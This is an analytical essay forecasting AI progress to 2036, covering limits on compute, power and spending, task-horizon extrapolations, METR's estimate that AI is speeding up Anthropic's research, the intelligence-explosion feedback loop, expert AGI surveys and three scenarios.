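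Forecasts of broader abilities have more often overestimated progress. Carlini recalls that in the 1970s the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky expected a machine with average human intelligence within three to eight years. According to Redwood Research, Anthropic told the US government in March 2025 that it expected AI to match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027. Models have since reached that level in parts of mathematics, but not in most disciplines. The AI 2027 scenario also overshot, by more than a hundredfold in Naam's comparison with daily work.

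Yet some of the people behind AI 2027 have also been surprised by the speed of progress. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate from METR's assessment of Anthropic that AI assistance has sped up progress to 1.7 times its historical rate. In August, even under their most aggressive model, the chance of such a large speed-up by November was less than 4%. All of them now expect AI to surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027. Previously, the most bullish of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had put the chance of this happening before 2029 at 50%.

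METR's assessment was the biggest reason for the change, despite its wide margin of error. If nostalgebraist is right that Anthropic's speed-up was a one-off gain from reinforcement learning, Lifland and colleagues may have overcorrected, as Cotra seems to have done in March.

All the horizon forecasts in the table except the S-curve missed by roughly one or two doublings. In the logistic example, going from 20% of the ceiling to the midpoint takes only two of the original doubling times. Even careful forecasters could therefore mistake the first half of a real slowdown for an ordinary forecasting error.

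## What ten years of progress could look like

A forecaster who extends today's trends to 2036 assumes that the inputs behind them will keep growing. So far, developers have had more computing power, electricity, data and money every year, and better methods for using them. Some of these inputs can't keep growing at their present rates for another ten years. But AI has begun to help with AI research, which could make up for shortages of other inputs.

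### What progress runs on

The computing power used in the largest training runs has grown fivefold per year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). At that rate, the largest run in 2036 would use about ten million times as much as today's. The table gives the recent growth rate of each input and a rough date when that input could start to limit progress.

| Input | Recent growth per year | Could bind |
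|---|---|---|
| Length of the largest training runs | 1.4-fold | About 2027 |
| Power for the largest runs | 2.2-fold | Around 2030 |
| Cost of the largest runs | 3.5-fold | Around 2030 |
| Computing power of new AI chips | 2.5-fold | Early 2030s |
| Text written by people | Slow | Already |
| Efficiency of training methods | About 2.8-fold | Unknown |

Training runs have little room left to get longer. Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months make no economic sense, because a developer would do better to wait for newer chips and methods. If runs stop getting longer, the fivefold growth in training compute drops to about 3.6-fold unless developers add chips faster.

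The leading labs can add chips faster than the industry as a whole because, as Epoch AI points out, they still use less than half of all AI computing power. But they can't increase their share for long. If the largest run grew fivefold each year and the supply of chips grew 2.5-fold, the largest run's share would double each year. If that share started at 1%, the largest run would need all the world's AI chips in less than seven years.

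In a 2024 study of how far training could grow by 2030, Epoch AI expected power to run short first and chip manufacturing next. It still thought that developers could train models by 2030 that exceed those of 2024 by as much as GPT-4 exceeded GPT-2. A later forecast by Epoch AI and the research institute EPRI puts the largest training runs of 2030 at 4 to 16 gigawatts. If their power use then grew 2.2-fold a year for six more years, it would reach 450 to 1,800 gigawatts. The United States uses about 500 gigawatts on average, so this growth has to slow before 2036.

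Finding so much power in one place is harder than finding it across a country. In 2025, Epoch AI projected that the leading AI supercomputer of June 2030 would need 9 gigawatts, more than any existing industrial site, according to PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*. OpenAI expects to have more than that by the end of 2027, but spread over many sites. The largest known data centre has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s, a standard Nvidia chip, and Meta's Hyperion should have the capacity of 3.7 million by January 2028. At that rate, the capacity of the largest site grows about 2.2-fold per year, so a lab that wants its training runs to grow faster will have to split them between sites.

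Larger sites also take longer to build. xAI finished its first Colossus cluster in 122 days, but a gigawatt site takes about two years. Investors therefore must commit money before they see what the previous expansion achieved, which is one reason Epoch AI expects growth in computing power to slow.

Money sets a firmer limit. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing power in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. If spending kept tripling every year, it would reach $4 trillion in 2030, about an eighth of American economic output, and exceed all of it in 2032. Revenue has so far grown even faster. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the leading companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in 2026. But for revenue to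 cover several more triplings of spending, AI would have to do a substantial share of all paid work.

When computing power grows fivefold in a year, the usual rule for balancing a model's size against its training data requires a little over twice as much text. Labs have nearly used up the open web, so they have to make up the difference with synthetic text and practice tasks, which are hard to produce for work that requires judgment.

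Of the inputs to AI progress, only better methods have no obvious limit. According to an estimate in Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, the computing power needed for a given result halves every 8 months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. But if Gundlach and colleagues are right that most of these gains appear only at larger scale, efficiency will also improve more slowly once growth in computing power slows.

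Computing power would grow a lot even in a much slower decade. If the largest training runs grew only 2.5-fold per year, as fast as the supply of new chips, they would be nearly 10,000 times as large in 2036, which is about as much as they have grown since 2020. If spending stayed flat and only chips improved, at the recent rate of 49% per year, they would be about 54 times as large.

### What a time horizon would mean in 2036

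The best models now have a time horizon of about 40 hours at 50% success. If that doubled every 14 months, in ten years it would reach about 15,000 hours, or 8 working years. If it doubled every seven months, it would reach nearly 3,000 working years. At the recent rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, it would reach more than 200 million working years.

One can imagine a person working alone for eight years on a long doctorate or a complicated product. Nobody has ever done 3,000 years of work alone. Teams do that much by dividing it among people who know different things, but the time horizon doesn't measure how well someone can divide work or lead a team. With a seven-month doubling time, the horizon would pass a forty-year career in spring 2033 and keep rising, but it would no longer describe any human ability.

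It would also be impossible to measure. METR would have to hire someone to start an eight-year task in 2028 to find out by 2036 how long a person takes to finish it.

Forecasters have a related problem with much shorter tasks. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, used the time horizon to predict when there would be an "Automated Coder", a system that a company would value so much that it would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. In April, Daniel Kokotajlo cut the 80% horizon he thought this required from three years to one (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). By August, the group wasn't sure that any finite horizon would correspond to an Automated Coder (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*).

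They now prefer to extrapolate uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. They estimate how long the gain in speed, which is 50% for an uplift of 1.5, takes to double. Uplift has a clear meaning at any size, but it is harder to measure because programmers have to estimate how long the same work would have taken without AI.

### How much AI already speeds up AI research

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published in November, is the most direct evidence so far. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equal to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data on benchmarks, training, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free tokens for the analysis.

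METR measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. One possible reason is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later progress. Another is that its rivals tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

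METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace of progress has doubled from 1 to 2, it would then be 1.2 without AI. AI would therefore be multiplying the pace by about 1.7 (2 divided by 1.2), which is the factor Lifland and colleagues use. If the pace has risen only to 1.4, the lower estimate, AI would be multiplying it by about 1.3.

The team confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration, but it thinks other factors mattered in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team also found nothing that would obviously stop the acceleration over the next year. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life".

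Readers have to take much of this on trust. Anthropic removed METR's estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures and details of the bottlenecks, saying they could help other developers move faster. It also cancelled a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

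METR contradicted Anthropic on important points, which makes it less likely that it simply adopted the company's view. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR's staff concluded Anthropic's public risk report from August understated the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

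A doubling of overall progress would require a much larger increase in researchers' productivity, as Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains. Progress comes from better methods and from more computing power, and AI has mainly sped up the methods. If methods account for a share s of progress and now advance x times as fast, the overall pace is

(1 − s) + s · x

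For this to equal 2, x must be 3 if s is one half, and 2.5 if s is two thirds. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, labour has to grow by a factor of x squared. Allowing for some uncertainty about x, Cotra gets 4 to 9 times as much effective labour. She raises this to about 10 because the easier discoveries come first.

Anthropic's staff have informally put the figure at about 12. This may be too high. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day in spring 2026 as in 2024, and called even that "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. The models have improved since spring, but a tenfold increase would still be surprising. If the true increase is smaller, either AI caused less of the acceleration than METR thinks, or experiments matter less than Cotra assumes.

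OpenAI's figures from September measure how much its researchers use AI, not how much faster they make progress. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that in mid-August the company's agents did 3.1 workdays of effort for every human workday. The median researcher spent more than $600 a day on agents, and the top tenth spent at least $7,000. Researchers were running more experiments per person than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025.

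Kahn calls the 3.1 days research output, but OpenAI's wording is "effort", and some of that effort fails. If every agent day were worth a full human day, labour would be 4.1 times as large, and Cotra's formula would give an overall pace of 1.5 to 1.7 times the old one. The real effect should be smaller, because ten people working side by side achieve less than one person working ten times as fast. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind these measures, and METR has found no matching change in the capability trend of OpenAI's models.

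### Whether the feedback can sustain itself

Better AI could speed up AI research, which would then produce even better AI and speed up the research further. Forethought, a research organisation, calls this the software feedback loop when the improvements come from better algorithms and training rather than from more or better chips. A strong enough loop could produce an intelligence explosion, in which capabilities rise ever faster.

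Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the loop into three stages: better models provide more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces better models. METR's findings led him to consider the first stage much stronger than he had thought. He raised his estimate of the second less, because computing power for experiments might still run short later. Some algorithms may also work only at larger scales, so researchers would need bigger training runs to discover their value. He thinks the third stage is slightly stronger than he had believed, because reinforcement learning brought large gains for the effort it took.

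Davidson is now much more confident that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderately more confident that an explosion would follow. A simple calculation explains why these are separate questions. Suppose that each unit of progress leads, after one trip round the loop, to r further units. These lead to r² more, and so on. In total, the original unit produces

1 + r + r² + … = 1 / (1 − r)

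units, as long as r is less than 1. With r at 0.5, feedback doubles the pace of progress and then stops adding to it. Only if r is 1 or more does the sum grow without limit.

*Where's the “intelligence explosion”?* (Naam, 2026) estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. That puts r in the formula between 0.1 and 0.2, so feedback would make progress only 11–25% faster. METR's results suggest a stronger loop. If AI has raised the pace 1.7-fold and the new pace is stable, r is about 0.4. With METR's lower estimate, r is about 0.2, the top of Naam's range. Both values are well below the 1 needed for the loop to sustain itself.

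But r can change. As long as people do part of the research, they limit how much better AI can add. That limit disappears if AI can do all of it, so the loop could be much stronger after full automation than today's r suggests. Harder discoveries and a shortage of chips would push r down.

*Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) summarises Naam's four main arguments: OpenAI's data show agents completing only short pieces of research; each improvement in AI speeds up research by less than the one before; keeping up the pace takes exponentially more computing power and money; and there was no sign of acceleration. METR's report weakened the last argument six weeks after Naam published it, but the other three remain. Smith adds that the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas do find faster progress, but each unit of it costs more than the last, and they conclude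 that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

Patel expects the opposite. In the essay Smith quotes, he argues that AI research resembles the mathematics in which models suddenly surpassed people, because researchers can check results and combine many existing ideas. This argument applies well to small experiments, but less well to ideas that can only be checked with a training run that costs billions of dollars. The TASTE results give little reason to think that models can choose which ideas are worth such a run.

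Even a strong feedback loop takes time to complete each cycle. Ord (2026) shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that capabilities can't grow towards infinity at a fixed date unless this time rapidly approaches zero. If each generation of models takes four months, only 30 generations fit into ten years, however much each one improves on the last. If the first generation took four months and each later one took half as long as the one before, an unlimited number would fit into eight months. Growth can also be faster than exponential without ever becoming infinite, a possibility that Ord thinks forecasters have neglected. For now, long training runs and physical experiments keep the time per generation well above zero.

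Davidson expects automated research to double or triple the pace of progress, even without an explosion in which progress keeps accelerating. At that rate, ten years would bring as much progress as 20 to 30 years at the old pace.

### Forecasts and what they forecast

Published forecasts range from 2027 to the second half of the century, but they describe different events.

| Forecaster | Event | Date |
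|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | A company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI | Probably 2027 |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | An automated AI researcher that works under human supervision | Goal of March 2028 |
| Superforecasters, spring 2026 | 80% success on eight-hour software tasks | Median 2028 |
| AI experts, spring 2026 | 80% success on eight-hour software tasks | Median 2030 |
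| Superforecasters, spring 2026 | AGI across all non-physical occupations | Median 2047, if before 2100 |
| AI experts, spring 2026 | AGI across all non-physical occupations | Median 2050, if before 2100 |

The last four rows come from *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the eighth survey of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The panel includes AI scientists, economists and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of prediction). The survey defines AGI as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. If AI fell short of this standard in a single occupation, the arrival of AGI would be delayed.

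The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. The median date of 2050 assumes that this happens, so the overall chance by 2050 is roughly 40%. Under the same assumption, experts gave a 25% chance of a date before 2039, or about 20% overall. Their forecast for 2036 is therefore low but far from zero.

These answers depend heavily on the definition used. The same experts' median forecast was 2030 for AI to do eight-hour software tasks and 2050 for AGI, a gap of 20 years. Differences between groups were smaller on the software question, where medians ranged from 2028 for superforecasters to 2037 for the general public. Futures of Intelligence's *The Most Likely Timeline to AGI* (2026) mentions a larger effect of definitions in other expert surveys, where the median moved by about 70 years when the question changed from AI doing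 all cognitive tasks to AI being able to take over every occupation.

Even when experts all used LEAP's definition, their median range for the middle half of the probability was 26 years, from 2039 to 2065. The panel has been too cautious about software. Its median forecast for the longest 80% horizon by the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours, but Claude Mythos reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed. If the best models of November follow Mythos's success curve, their horizon would be about 7 hours. That would put them close to a milestone that the median expert expected in 2030.

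Lifland and colleagues have changed their forecasts often. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to 75%. After METR's report, they calculated that AI's help with research was five months ahead of the scenario. These findings can both be true because they compare different quantities. Their forecast of 2027 also assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. It concerns AI research alone, so a system could surpass every AI researcher and still fail LEAP's test because it performed poorly at legal work.

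Mowshowitz also quotes a forecast by Benjamin Todd that gives a similar date. Todd extrapolated the growth in the share of Anthropic's research that Claude leads, and found that the research would be close to fully automated by the end of 2027. Claude led almost none of it as late as February, so the forecast depends on a very short history.

Some sceptics put the chance of AGI by 2032 below 0.1%, which is too confident, even though present LLMs are far from meeting their definition. They define AGI as a system that thinks, plans and learns as people do, from no more examples than people need. On this definition, a company could automate most office work with fast, cheap models that learn inefficiently and still not have AGI. By Alexander's rule, allowing two years for deployment, an invention as important as the transformer would have about a 30% chance of being in use by 2032. The chance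 of AGI could then be below 0.1% only if such an invention had less than a 1 in 300 chance of being enough to produce it.

### Three paths to 2036

The next table gives dates under three assumptions about the doubling time. It starts from a 40-hour horizon in December 2026 and uses Mythos's success curve to estimate when agents would succeed at 99% of eight-hour tasks. For daily work, it starts from the 16-minute horizon that OpenAI's data imply at 80% success, and assumes that agents improve as fast at daily work as they do on tests.

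| | Gains fade | Steady gains | Rapid self-improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per doubling | 3.6 months, then half as long again each time | 7 months | 3.6 months, then 10% shorter each time |
| 50% horizon at the end of 2027 | 210 hours | 130 hours | 580 hours |
| 99% on eight-hour test tasks | 2032 | 2030 | 2028 |
| 99% on eight-hour tasks in daily work | After 2036 | 2033 | End of 2028 |

The fading path would be ahead of the steady one until early 2029, because it starts from today's fast pace. For the next two years, the horizon alone will therefore be of little use for predicting the rest of the decade.

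In a scenario where gains fade, money and electricity run short around 2030, and nobody finds a new technique that improves models as much as reinforcement learning did in 2024. Agents' task horizon still reaches almost three working years by 2036. They become dependable at well-specified software jobs that a computer can check, but people continue to review most other work. If success rates fall with task length as they did for Opus 4.6, rather than as they did for Mythos, agents don't reach 99% success even on the test tasks.

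In academic work, models would still be better than specialists at solving the problems people give them in mathematics and similar fields. They would remain assistants in history and philosophy, and people would still choose the research questions. An early sign of this outcome would be smaller gains from each doubling of computing power at several companies at once.

**Steady gains.** In this scenario, computing power grows more slowly after 2030, but better methods and AI's help with research make up for the slowdown. Companies could leave most day-long office tasks to agents by about 2033, if the tasks resemble those OpenAI's researchers delegate. Agents would still need some form of lasting memory to take over whole jobs, as Karpathy's ten-year estimate assumed.

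Models on this path surpass specialists at solving the problems they are given in many sciences, including some where a laboratory test takes a few weeks. Their judgment catches up later and may match an ordinary expert's by the early 2030s. Even if it becomes superhuman by 2036, evidence of that may not come until later. The clearest early sign would be models that score well above 60% on new versions of TASTE while their time horizon in daily work keeps doubling about every five months.

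**Rapid self-improvement.** This path requires AI to take over most AI research within two or three years and r to approach or exceed 1. The table's formula gives an infinite horizon at the end of 2029, which, by Ord's argument, would require the time per generation to fall to zero. More realistically, growth would be very fast for several years, then slow as the need for chips and large experiments began to limit progress.

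Models would become reliable in daily work before 2030, partly because automated researchers could work directly on their memory and careless errors. Superhuman expertise would spread from mathematics to any field where thinking is the main constraint. In fields that depend on year-long experiments, researchers could run only a few rounds of them before 2036.

Labs could also choose to slow down. According to Kahn, Pachocki expects progress to depend increasingly on whether labs can trust their monitoring of models, and he hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common. If they don't, the sign to watch for is progress speeding up further at more than one company during 2027, without faster growth in computing power. That would be evidence against nostalgebraist's explanation that reinforcement learning gave each company a single boost.
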